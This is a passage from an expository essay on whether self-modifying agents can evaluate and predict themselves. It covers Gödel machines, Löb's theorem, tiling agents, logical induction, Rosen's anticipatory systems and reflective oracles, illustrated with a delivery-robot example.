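
### Why one proof is supposed to cover every level

If the machine doesn't run the rewrite, *p* continues, including its search for other rewrites. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore covers any rewrites the machine might find later.

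Suppose the robot has 1,000 working days left and considers rewrite A, which saves 5 minutes a day but deletes the proof searcher. A would save 5,000 minutes in total. If further search would produce rewrite B after 30 days, and B saves 8 minutes a day, waiting would save 970 × 8 = 7,760 minutes. The target theorem for A is then false, so a robot with true axioms can't prove it. If B would take 500 days to find, waiting would save only 4,000 minutes, and the robot should adopt A.

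Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it adopts through a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce an alternative.

The left-hand side likewise covers everything the rewritten machine will do, including its later rewrites. If A contained a faulty proof searcher that would later allow a disastrous change, that would lower the utility of adopting A. Schmidhuber concludes that a single proof covers all further self-modifications that the present one affects, so the meta-levels are "collapsed into one". The axioms also specify how computing time affects utility, so *u* already accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, whereas Horvitz and Breese needed a separate budget for it.

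The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It follows almost directly from the target theorem, which already compares switching to a rewrite with waiting. It doesn't imply that the machine will ever find a proof, and a rewrite that is better than waiting may still be far from the best one that exists.

### What the designers have to grant

The axioms have to be true as well as consistent. Suppose they include the statement that every bridge is always open to traffic, and nothing else in them contradicts it. The robot can then correctly prove that deleting its bridge check saves time, and it will drive up to a raised bridge even though the proof was valid. The machine can change its axioms only after a proof from the axioms it already has, so it ultimately relies on the people who wrote the first axioms to have got them right.

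True axioms are harder to supply when the environment is uncertain. Schmidhuber includes axioms about probability, so that the proofs concern expected reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such an agent still has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, and that because these priors are arbitrary, proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection seems right for a new route search, whose expected benefit depends on how often bridges close. It is much weaker against a proof about code alone, such as the one about the sorting routine.

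A Gödel machine must also ignore an improvement if it can't prove the benefit. The proof may take more time or memory than the machine has, or it may not exist. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms.

Rice's theorem, a related result, seems to limit such proofs even further. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behavior has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in its lifetime. He admits that usually nobody knows in advance whether a provable improvement exists.

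Some target theorems look easy to prove. In one example, an agent with an empty fridge notices at 8 p.m. that the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now without working out every detail of the route. In another, repeatedly pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, but the agent's initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the agent should skip the set-up and press the lever.

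A third example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If the rewrite takes 2 seconds and saves a hundredth of a second per run, it makes up that time after 200 runs. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove such a change worthwhile without calculating how much reward it will bring.

### Searching, acting and reading one's own memory

The initial proof searcher uses a version of Levin search, which again divides running time among programs according to their probability. If some fast program can write the required proofs, the search takes at most a constant multiple of that program's running time, though the constant can be enormous.

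Suppose the program consists of ten instructions, each chosen from 16 possibilities, and takes 1,000 steps to run. Its initial probability is about one in a trillion. The round of search that gives it enough time to finish can take about 10¹⁵ steps, or 13 days at a billion steps per second. With twenty instructions instead of ten, that round can take 39 billion years.

Schmidhuber expects the machine to remove such delays by rewriting its searcher and reusing proof-writing programs that have worked before. But it has to use its original searcher to find the first proof.

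Meanwhile the robot still has parcels to deliver, so the machine has to divide its time between searching for proofs and acting. Schmidhuber lists a change in this division among the simplest rewrites a machine might make. Until the machine finds a proof for such a change, it must keep the division its designers chose. A robot that starts out spending nine tenths of its time on proofs will deliver very little while it looks for a proof that it should spend less.

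A subtler problem is that some of the machine's memory changes while the machine inspects it. One instruction turns the current contents of memory into a theorem, so that the machine can reason about what has actually happened. But the instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, changes many times before the machine finishes reading it. Even a successful reading is slightly out of date. In Schmidhuber's example, a request made at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about step 7,775,555.

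His machine therefore first checks whether the reading procedure could alter the memory it reads, and if so, it makes no theorem. The hardware could also store periodic copies of fast-changing values. The machine can sometimes deduce a value that it can't read, but it may be unable to learn a few others, even though it is free to rewrite its entire program.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber set out to build the machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and published another paper on it in 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, interviewed Steunebrink in 2013. In the interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he recalled that programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save expensive memory but mostly gave it up because it led to errors. He thought automated reasoning was becoming good enough for a machine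 to decide for itself when, where and how to change its code. A Gödel machine was still under construction at the time.

### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that rewrites its proof searcher must determine the value of future proofs, but there is a limit to what any theory can prove about its own proofs.

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules of inference, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T ⊢ P means that T proves the sentence P. □P is the sentence "T contains a proof of P", which logicians can express in T itself by representing proofs as numbers. Anyone who trusts T will accept □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true", for every P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a proof that

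if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if P is provable, then P is true" (□P → P) only for sentences P that it proves anyway. Suppose P is the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P amounts to "T is consistent". If T proved that, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P" (□L → P).

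1. Assume that T ⊢ □P → P.
2. Because L is equivalent to □L → P, a proof of L yields a proof of □L → P. T can show this, so T ⊢ □L → □(□L → P).
3. Anyone can verify a proof of L mechanically, and T can represent the verification. So T ⊢ □L → □□L.
4. A proof of □L → P and a proof of □L together give a proof of P. Hence T ⊢ □L → □P.
5. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ □L → P.
6. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T can verify this proof, so T ⊢ □L, and with step 5, T ⊢ P.

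### Approving a successor that uses the same theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A changed version of an agent counts as its successor. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into Löb's theorem, a difficulty now known as the **Löbian obstacle**.

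Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple version. Their agent has a default action for each situation. One component suggests alternatives, and another checks the proofs that come with them. The agent takes an alternative only if it has a proof in T that the alternative is at least as good as the default.

Suppose the delivery robot works this way and considers a successor with the same theory T and an equally safe default, but with a component that is better at suggesting actions. Let G(a) mean "action *a* is at least as good as the successor's default".

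1. The robot needs a proof in T that the successor will do at least as well as its default.
2. It reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will either take the default or find a proof in T of G(a) for the action it takes.
3. In the first case there is nothing more to show. In the second, the robot knows □G(a) and needs G(a).
4. It can't tell which action the successor will choose, so it needs □G(a) → G(a) for every possible action.
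5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove all of these only if it already proves G(a) for every possible action, including driving into the river.

Any sensible default is better than at least one other action, so a robot with true axioms can't complete the argument. Its designers can, because they believe that whatever T proves is true. The robot can't derive that belief from T alone.

Step 4 determines which changes the obstacle affects. If the robot could list all the successor's choices, it might prove each one good separately. But a better suggesting component is useful because it finds actions the robot would have missed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) requires an account of trust to work even if the agent can't predict what its successor will do. It calls this requirement the Vingean Principle and credits it to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A faster sorting routine with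 identical output doesn't raise the problem, since the robot can compare the old and new outputs without relying on any future proof.

It would be worse for the robot and its successor to share a theory with an axiom that whatever this same theory proves is true. Such a theory proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and can prove anything. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger without formal logic, using the **procrastination paradox**. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that somebody will press it later. Either outcome is acceptable, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

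An agent that uses an ordinary theory presses the button at once, because it can't prove that waiting is safe. In this case the Löbian obstacle protects the agent. A good solution has to let the agent trust its successors without letting it postpone its work forever.

### Chains of theories

The robot can avoid Löb's theorem by giving its successor a different theory from its own. Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already discussed. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Each further theory contains the one before it, plus the principle that whatever the earlier theory proves is true:

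Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + (□P → P for every P, where □ means "provable in Tₙ").

An agent that uses T₇ can then complete the argument for a successor that uses T₆. The argument isn't circular, because T₇ has an axiom that T₆ can be trusted, but T₆ has no such axiom about T₇.

That successor can approve one with T₅, and so on, but the agent with T₀ can't justify another rewrite in this way, so the chain allows seven rewrites. Starting with a higher number only delays the end. A robot that began with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a minute would reach T₀ in less than two years. Each version also has a weaker theory than the one before, so the last versions, which are supposed to be the better agents, may be unable to prove an improvement that the first could have proved.

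Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the *next* one can be trusted, so an agent never runs out of theories to move to. All the theories prove only true statements, but the trust extends only to statements of the form "for every number *m*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "The robot stays out of the river up to minute *m*, for every *m*" has this form, provided a computer can simulate the environment.

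Fallenstein and Soares restate expected reward as a sum over future moments in which later rewards count for less, and they require all the numbers to be rational and computable. With those restrictions, an agent can justify an indefinite series of rewrites of itself. They still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a more modest arrangement, in which the second agent may only think and the first keeps control of action. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that it can't change some parts of its code. For instance, the delivery robot could install a new component to suggest routes, while the old component still checked the proofs and drove. The robot would then need to trust a few particular conclusions instead of everything its successor might do. But it could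 never improve the component that checks and acts, and the Gödel machine was supposed to have no such fixed part.

### How far the obstacle reaches the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine. The machine can't prove its own theory consistent, so it can't show that another Gödel machine with the same theory will make good decisions. It could instead accept only successors with weaker theories, but that leads back to the finite chain.

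The other difficulty concerns the alternative to switching, which is to remain a Gödel machine. The machine can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the searcher might find a "proof" for any rewrite, including the best one possible. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on would give the best possible result, so it can't prove that a particular switch would be better. Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem, in which the rewrite only has to be at least as good as carrying on. That doesn't help, because the machine would still have to prove that the switch matches the best possible result.

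Schmidhuber never claimed that the Gödel machine could prove every good change. He states the limits of provability at the outset and adds that if no proof of a rewrite's benefit exists, "humans cannot do much either". His theorem applies only once the machine has found a target theorem, so the obstacle doesn't refute it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that the machine can still act despite the obstacle, following an ordinary reward-maximising policy while it looks for proofs, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents need a proof that creating a successor will achieve their goal.

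Some of Schmidhuber's examples also seem to survive. Suppose the axioms limit reward to one unit per step, and pressing the lever always earns that unit. Then continuing the set-up phase earns less than pressing the lever now, even with the best luck. An inconsistency in the theory couldn't change that comparison, and a machine that only presses a lever makes no further decisions based on proofs.

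The faster proof searcher is harder to justify. It finds the same rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. To prove in general that they are, the machine would need the principle that its own theory approves only good rewrites, but Löb's theorem prevents it from having that principle. The obstacle is therefore most serious for changes to the prover itself, where Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all levels matters most. The machine may still find special arguments for particular changes of this kind, but it can't use the simple argument that persuades its designers.

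### Reasoning without full certainty

One response is to change the logic the agent reasons with. Step 3 in the proof of Löb's theorem assumes that whenever a sentence is provable, its provability is provable too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that can know something without knowing that they know it. What they know is true, they don't believe contradictions, and they have strong evidence for what they believe. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic for either knowledge or belief.

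The paper describes such agents as more realistic models of people with imperfect information. But for a machine that acts on formal proofs in a theory such as ZFC, step 3 is a fact about the theory, so the designers can't remove it. To avoid it, they would have to replace proof with another kind of evidence and explain why the machine should rely on it.

Using probabilities instead of proofs is the obvious way to try to avoid Löb's theorem, but it doesn't by itself make self-trust safe. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, had almost the same problem with the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems.

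The best-known theory of probabilities for mathematical statements is **logical induction**, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor gives each statement a probability and revises it over time as a separate process slowly proves theorems. The theory treats these probabilities as prices, so if a statement has a probability of 0.6, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true costs 60 cents. It requires that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If such a program could detect a lasting error in the prices, it could profit from it endlessly, so a logical inductor has to correct such errors. Savage's gambler could use this method to give each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of about one in ten, as long as no fast program can predict the digits.

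The method also gives an agent a form of trust in its later self. Let φ be a statement, and let F be the claim that φ will have a probability above *p* on some chosen later day. The self-trust property is roughly

P(φ and F) ≳ p × P(F),

where P is the probability the agent assigns today. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at *p* with a gradual one, which avoids paradoxical sentences about the cut-off.

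Suppose φ is "the new planner always finishes within ten seconds". If the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will later be more than 90 per cent sure of φ, it should now give a probability of at least about 54 per cent that φ is true and that it will later be that sure of it. The robot defers to its later opinion without knowing what that opinion will be, as the Vingean Principle requires. Unlike the principle that T could not prove, this form of self-trust allows for error, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

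The main weakness is the sign ≳, which means only that, over a whole series of such statements, any shortfall shrinks towards zero as the days go on. It doesn't limit the shortfall on a given day, and there is no general way to calculate how long the agent must wait before the shortfall is small. If the probabilities for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because the definition concerns only the long run.

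A delivery robot that must decide on day 100 whether to install a new planner therefore gets no assurance about that decision. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use because it must account for more and more trading programs. This matters for any agent with limited computing resources. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, stress that a real agent is part of its environment and must rely on models small enough to fit inside itself.

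*Understanding Trust* addresses a narrower question, which lets it obtain results that don't depend on a limit. One version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that other version, given the chance. Demski and colleagues study agents that choose what they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they would face. In the simplest case, the agent selects its entire policy in a single calculation. They assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, some other policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

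But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that fixes its whole policy beforehand has no later decisions left to trust. So they turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90 per cent sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4.50 on average and pressing green only $1. It therefore presses red, although pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times.

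An agent with this weakness might have good reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can prove otherwise only by assuming that no such traps exist, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable" as a basis for self-trust. They then explore finer assumptions, and present all the results as mathematical sketches.

The assumption that only outward behaviour matters also leaves out the time and computation that thinking takes. Two planners that send the robot down the same streets count as equally good, even if one searches for longer. The theorem would give the robot no reason to replace a slow planner with a fast one, although that is the change the robot set out to judge.

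## Can a system hold a model that predicts itself?

An agent that has no proof and no time to test a change might still forecast the result. To do so, it needs a **self-model**, an internal representation of its own workings or future behaviour. The delivery robot could use one to estimate how its day would go with a ten-second search limit before changing the limit.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen built a general theory of systems that contain predictive models of themselves, their environment or both. He presented it in *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012), which he wrote in 1979 and first published in 1985. An **anticipatory system** changes its present state according to what its model predicts for a later time.

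Taken literally, anticipation means that a present change depends on future circumstances. Rosen notes that scientists routinely excluded it from study because it seemed to put the effect before the cause. A predictive model removes this problem because its forecast exists now and is based on past and present information. Louie (2010) likewise concludes in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* that anticipatory systems do not violate causality.

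### A system, a faster model and effectors

Poli (2014), in *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*, sets out Rosen's basic arrangement. It has three parts:

- S, the system whose future matters, which may be an organism, an economy or a robot;
- M, a model of S that runs faster than S does;
- E, a set of effectors through which M can change S or what S receives from its surroundings.

The designer divides the states of S into desirable and undesirable. While the model stays in desirable states, the effectors do nothing. When the model enters an undesirable state, S is due to enter the corresponding state later, so the effectors act now to prevent it. Information from S keeps the model M up to date.

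The model has to stay in step with the system. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, express this as a condition on two routes to the same result. In simplified notation,

code(T(s)) = T′(code(s)).

Here *s* is the system's present state, T is the change it undergoes over some period, "code" translates a state of the system into a state of the model, and T′ is the model's rule of change. Translating the system's later state must give the same result as translating its present state and then running the model, and the model must finish before the system reaches that later state.

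Suppose the delivery robot's battery is at 60 per cent at 9 a.m. and loses 10 points an hour. The model stores the charge as a number and subtracts 10 for each hour. Within a fraction of a second, it predicts that the charge will fall to 20 per cent at 1 p.m. The designers have marked that level as undesirable, so the effectors send the robot to the charger at noon.

The idea of a machine that models its own survival is older than Rosen's book. *Anticipation and dynamics* (Nadin, 2010) describes a model of the self-preservation instinct that Antonín Svoboda published in 1960. In the model, a computer subject to external disturbances used past experience to estimate what would happen to it.

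### Forecasts that change what they predict

At 1 p.m. the robot's battery is at 90 per cent instead of the forecast 20. The forecast would have been right if the robot had not used the charger. If the robot updates its model by comparing the two figures, it may conclude that its battery gains charge on the road. The next day it would forecast no trouble, skip the charger and run out of power in the street.

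One remedy is to store the forecast with its condition, "if the robot does not recharge", and to compare it only with readings from before noon. Another is to add the effectors' rule to the model, which then correctly predicts 90 per cent. But a robot that uses only this second forecast may find no reason to recharge, because the forecast shows no problem. It needs to compare forecasts with and without recharging to decide whether to recharge.

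The two can be hard to separate when the action depends on the size of the forecast. Suppose the depot predicts the delay on the bridge road each morning and shares the figure with all its robots. If the predicted delay is *x* minutes, 40 − 2x robots take the bridge road, and each adds half a minute to the delay. The actual delay is then

0.5 × (40 − 2x) = 20 − x.

If the depot forecasts a delay of 4 minutes, 32 robots go out on the road and the delay is 16 minutes. If it then forecasts 16, only 8 robots go out and the delay is 4. When the depot uses each day's result as the next day's forecast, it alternates between these two forecasts and is always wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 10 minutes, which leads to 20 robots going out. Like Lipman's set of options, this forecast is a fixed point. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that Rosen's condition must become a fixed-point condition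 for living things in general, because organisms help shape the environments they anticipate.

### Bad models, bad effectors and side effects

Poli groups the failures of anticipatory systems under three headings. A model can be bad because it omits a relevant variable, has the wrong rule for how the system changes, or matches its own states to the wrong states of the system. It can also be the wrong kind of model, such as one that describes anticipatory behaviour without allowing for anticipation. The robot made that mistake when it treated the effect of its own recharging as a property of the battery.

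Effectors can be bad because they cannot steer the system, because they change its variables in the wrong way, or because they follow a faulty program. A robot that correctly predicts a flat battery gains nothing if the only charger is three hours away.

Side effects are the most interesting group because Poli reports that they arise even when the model and the effectors are perfect. The same internal structure usually serves several activities, but a model of one activity includes only the variables relevant to it. Suppose the delivery robot downloads news of bridge closures in the background while it searches for a route. A model of the search that includes how long it takes and how good the routes are correctly predicts how both will change when the time limit falls to ten seconds, but not that the download will stop before it finishes.

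"Perfect" in this claim must mean perfect for the activity in question, since a model that included the download would have predicted the trouble. The claim then also requires that no model of a truly complex system captures all the ways it can interact with other systems. That is plausible for an organism. A designer can come closer to a complete model of a small program, but not nearly as close once the program is driving a car through a city.

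A good model can also become a bad one. Judith Rosen, in her preface to the second edition of her father's book, gives the example of plants in western New York. Native plants begin to go dormant in August in response to cues such as changing day length. Plants from places with milder winters keep flowering in the same gardens until the first freeze kills them. She adds that nothing within a model shows that the system it describes has changed, so the organism keeps following forecasts based on old information.

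### Who builds the model?

The garden plants did not build their own models of the seasons. In *Whose Anticipations?*, Riegler (2004) asks who or what constructs anticipations. He challenges an assumption he finds in Rosen's definition, that a cognitive system actively builds a predictive model and then uses it to anticipate. He argues that implicit anticipation underlies every other form, because the decision maker in the other forms cannot be conscious.

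Poli distinguishes explicit from implicit models by whether the system is aware of them, and holds that both kinds of anticipation depend on models. This is consistent with Rosen's definition, which requires a model but doesn't require anyone to be conscious of it. Rosen also set that question aside deliberately. In his preface, he says he will study how model-based behaviour works, regardless of the model's origin or quality.

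The origin of an agent's anticipations matters a great deal for self-evaluation. If the agent had to construct each one deliberately, it would have to choose how to do so, and the regress of procedures would begin again. Implicit models avoid this because the agent uses them without having selected them, but it cannot easily inspect them. For example, if a robot's designers built "bridges are open at noon" into the layout of its map, the robot may never treat this as an assumption it could test.

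Soto-Astorga and Letelier set a stricter standard than Rosen's short definition. They require the model to help preserve some property of the system that contains it, such as its organisation, and they conclude that current AI systems, including large language models, only react. But under the short definition, any program that simulates its surroundings and acts on the result is anticipatory. The delivery robot meets that definition when it plans around its battery, even though it doesn't build or maintain itself as an organism does.

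### The model inside the model

The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the soil of England. It would have to show everything in the country, including the map itself, which would contain a smaller map, and so on without end. A complete self-model faces the same problem if it is part of the system it models, because it must then contain a model of itself.

Suppose the robot has ten billion bytes of memory and its self-model takes up a tenth of them. If that model's model of itself gets a tenth of that space, and so on, the tenth model in the series has one byte. The whole series fits in finite memory as long as each model can be cruder than the one that contains it. But if every model has to record the contents of the whole memory byte by byte, even the first won't fit in its allotted space.

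The regress therefore arises only if the model must contain a complete description of the system, including itself. A designer can avoid it by leaving out some detail, storing instructions for producing the description instead of the description itself, or excluding the part of the system that does the modelling.

### A coarse model of oneself

A useful self-model may consist of only a few numbers. The delivery robot could record how many trips it makes, how long each search takes, how much driving time a shorter search adds and how long a review of its log takes. These four numbers are enough to predict that the ten-second search saves eight minutes a day.

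The model includes the robot's own modelling, but only as time lost to the review. It doesn't describe what happens during the review, so nothing inside the review has to be modelled again. According to Poli, this can work because a model of a single activity can always be simpler than a model of the whole system. This simplification leads to the side effects already described, because someone has to decide which variables to leave out before anyone knows which ones will matter.

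### A program that obtains its own code

Coarseness is not the only option if the agent needs an exact description of its program. The following instruction reproduces itself:

Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The phrase appears once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy, so the instruction doesn't contain a complete copy of itself, but following it produces one. Schmidhuber used the same fact to put a description of the Gödel machine into its own axioms.

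The logician Stephen Kleene published the general result in 1938. His **recursion theorem** concerns any computable task t(p, x) that uses the code of a program *p* and an ordinary input *x*. It states that some program *e* performs this task with its own code in the place of *p*:

e(x) = t(e, x).

The proof builds *e* in three steps.

1. For any program *q* that takes two inputs, let d(q) be the program "on input *x*, run *q* with the code of *q* as its first input and *x* as its second". Producing d(q) from *q* is simple editing.
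2. Let *v* be the program that takes *q* and *x*, works out d(q), and then performs t(d(q), x).
3. Let *e* be d(v). Running *e* on *x* means running *v* on *v* and *x*, and that means performing t(d(v), x), which is t(e, x).

If the task is "count the instructions in *p*", the theorem yields a program that returns its own length. If the task is "list the instructions in *p* that mention bridges", the robot can find every place in its code that depends on bridges. The program produces its description when it needs one, so it doesn't have to contain an infinite series of copies.

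The program obtains only its code. It needs something like the reflective interpreters of 3-Lisp to access the present contents of its memory, and it has to analyse the code or run it to determine what the code will do.

### Agents that leave out the part that anticipates

The computer scientists Bertil Ekdahl, Eric Astor and Paul Davidsson turned Rosen's arrangement into a design for software agents in *Toward Anticipatory Agents* (1995). Davidsson developed the design further in *Learning by Linear Anticipation in Multi-Agent Systems* (1997).

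An agent of this kind has a Reactor, which maps each situation directly to an action by fixed rules, and an Anticipator above it. The Anticipator has a model of the world in which the agent appears only as its Reactor. While the Reactor controls the agent, the Anticipator repeats a short cycle:

1. It looks up what the Reactor would do in the simulated situation.
2. It works out the situation that would follow.
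3. It checks whether that situation is undesirable.
4. If so, it changes the real Reactor so as to avoid that situation. If not, it goes on to the next simulated step.

The Anticipator does not appear in its own model, so the series of models within models never starts. The method is also quick. A planner that considers four actions at each of ten steps may have to examine 4¹⁰ sequences, or more than a million. The Reactor's rules pick one action in each situation, so the Anticipator examines only one sequence of ten steps. Davidsson called this linear anticipation.

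Suppose the delivery robot's Reactor always turns towards its destination. With the Reactor alone, the robot would drive out of a dead end, turn back towards the destination and drive in again, because the Reactor has no memory of having been there. The Anticipator simulates twenty steps ahead, finds the robot back in an earlier situation, and marks the street as closed in the Reactor's rules before the robot gets there.

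Davidsson and his colleagues tested the design in simulated worlds where agents had to find their way around obstacles and collect targets. In some experiments, agents worked as a team. The Anticipator modelled the others as Reactors too, so it could foresee that two agents were heading for the same target and send one elsewhere. In other experiments, agents competed, and an anticipating agent could give up a target that a rival would reach first. Davidsson reports that the anticipating agents performed better than agents with the same Reactor and no Anticipator, and describes the results for competing agents as promising.

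These comparisons used small artificial worlds and a deliberately simple alternative, so they show that a partial self-model can be worth having, but not how far the method extends. The method needs a world model that is accurate for as many steps as the Anticipator looks ahead, which is much harder to provide for a city than for a simulation.

The forecasts also have the same hidden condition as the battery forecast. The Anticipator predicts what the Reactor will do if nobody interferes, but the Anticipator itself will interfere. A forecast of trouble in fifty steps may be wrong because the Anticipator changes the rules after twenty. After each correction, it has to simulate the changed Reactor again, since the correction may lead to a different dead end. No part of the agent forecasts the Anticipator's mistakes, so if it wrongly marks useful streets as closed, the Reactor avoids them.

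### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose someone wants to write a program P that correctly predicts which way any robot will turn at a junction. P receives the robot's code and a description of the junction, and always finishes by announcing "left" or "right".

For any program P that predicts which way a robot will turn at a junction, we can build a robot that P gets wrong. By the recursion theorem, the robot can obtain its own code. At the junction, it runs P on that code and turns the opposite way from P's prediction, so no such program predicts every robot correctly. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it resembles reversing every entry on the diagonal of a table that lists what each robot does when given each robot's code.

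Self-evaluation calls for a forecast that is always available to the agent before it acts and is correct whatever the agent does with it. The argument rules out that combination, but the robot still follows its program and can be predicted in other ways. A second predictor can run the robot's code, including the step where it consults P, and correctly report which way the robot turns. That predictor fails in turn for another robot that consults it. A forecast in a sealed envelope can also be right, because the robot can't react to it.

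Few agents try to falsify forecasts about themselves, but an agent can do so just by acting sensibly. For example, if thieves wait wherever they expect a robot to go, a robot that predicts it will take the bridge road may avoid that road because of the prediction. The Anticipator is built to prevent the trouble it forecasts, which makes the forecasts false when it succeeds.

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own proofs, while the diagonal argument limits what it can compute about its own choices, even if it predicts them without using proofs.

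### Full self-simulation saves no time

A robot might try to find out what it will do by running a complete copy of itself. If the robot takes *t* steps to decide and simulates all of them before deciding, it needs *t* steps for the simulation and at least one more to use the result. So

t ≥ t + 1,

which no finite number satisfies. In practice the simulated robot starts its own simulation, the robot inside that one does the same, and none of them ever turns at the junction. The recursion theorem makes it easy to write this program but does nothing to make it finish.

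The robot could instead simulate a copy of itself that skips the simulation. Davidsson and his colleagues accepted that the forecast would then be about a slightly different robot. Even this copy runs no faster than the original would without the simulation, unless the robot uses a faster computer for it or simplifies the simulation.

Analysis can predict many programs without running them. For example, a single addition gives the result of a loop that adds 1 to a number a million times. But a time-limited version of the diagonal argument rules out a shortcut that works for every agent. If a predictor always finishes within 900,000 steps and a robot may use a million, the robot has time to run the predictor and turn the other way. A predictor that is right about all such robots must sometimes take about as long as the robots themselves, so its forecast comes too late to be useful.

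Rosen's requirement that the model run faster than the system therefore limits an agent that models itself. The model must leave something out to gain speed, or it works only for agents whose behaviour has a pattern it can exploit.

### Consistent answers through chance

The depot could make a forecast of the delay on the bridge road that came true because the forecast could take any value within a range. A prediction of the contrary robot's choice can't come true if it must be either "left" or "right", because the robot does the opposite of what is predicted. Allowing the prediction to be a probability provides values between those two options.

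Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is a source of answers that a program can use without computing them. A question consists of a program that outputs 1 or 0, possibly by chance, and a probability *p*. A **reflective oracle** follows three rules:

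- if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers "yes";
- if it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers "no";
- otherwise, the oracle may choose its answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose the contrary robot asks the oracle whether the robot will turn left with probability greater than one half. The robot turns right if the answer is "yes" and left if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability *q*, the robot turns left with probability 1 − *q*.

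If 1 − *q* were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time. Then *q* would be 1, and the robot would never turn left. If 1 − *q* were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, and the robot would always turn left. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be ½. The probability of a left turn is then exactly one half, and the rules permit a random answer.

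Fallenstein and colleagues prove that odds of this kind exist for all questions at once. They use a fixed-point theorem like the one John Nash used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. Agents that use a reflective oracle to predict one another and pick the action with the highest expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy.

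Under this solution, the contrary robot learns that it is equally likely to turn left or right, which is true but doesn't help anyone who needs to know which street to clear. Some questions also have more than one consistent answer. Suppose a robot asks an oracle whether it will turn left, then turns left if the answer is "yes" and right if it is "no". An oracle that always answers "yes" is correct about this robot, and so is one that always answers "no", because the answer determines what the robot does.

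No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that a program can approximate one through a series of guesses that eventually settle. Nobody can tell in general when a guess is final, so a robot at a junction couldn't safely wait for the final one. Reflective oracles show that self-prediction is free of contradiction, but they don't make it practical.

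### Choosing by predicting one's own choices

Self-prediction can also replace part of an agent's planning. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches through all its possible future actions for the best plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt et al., 2023) defines a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own later actions instead of searching over them.

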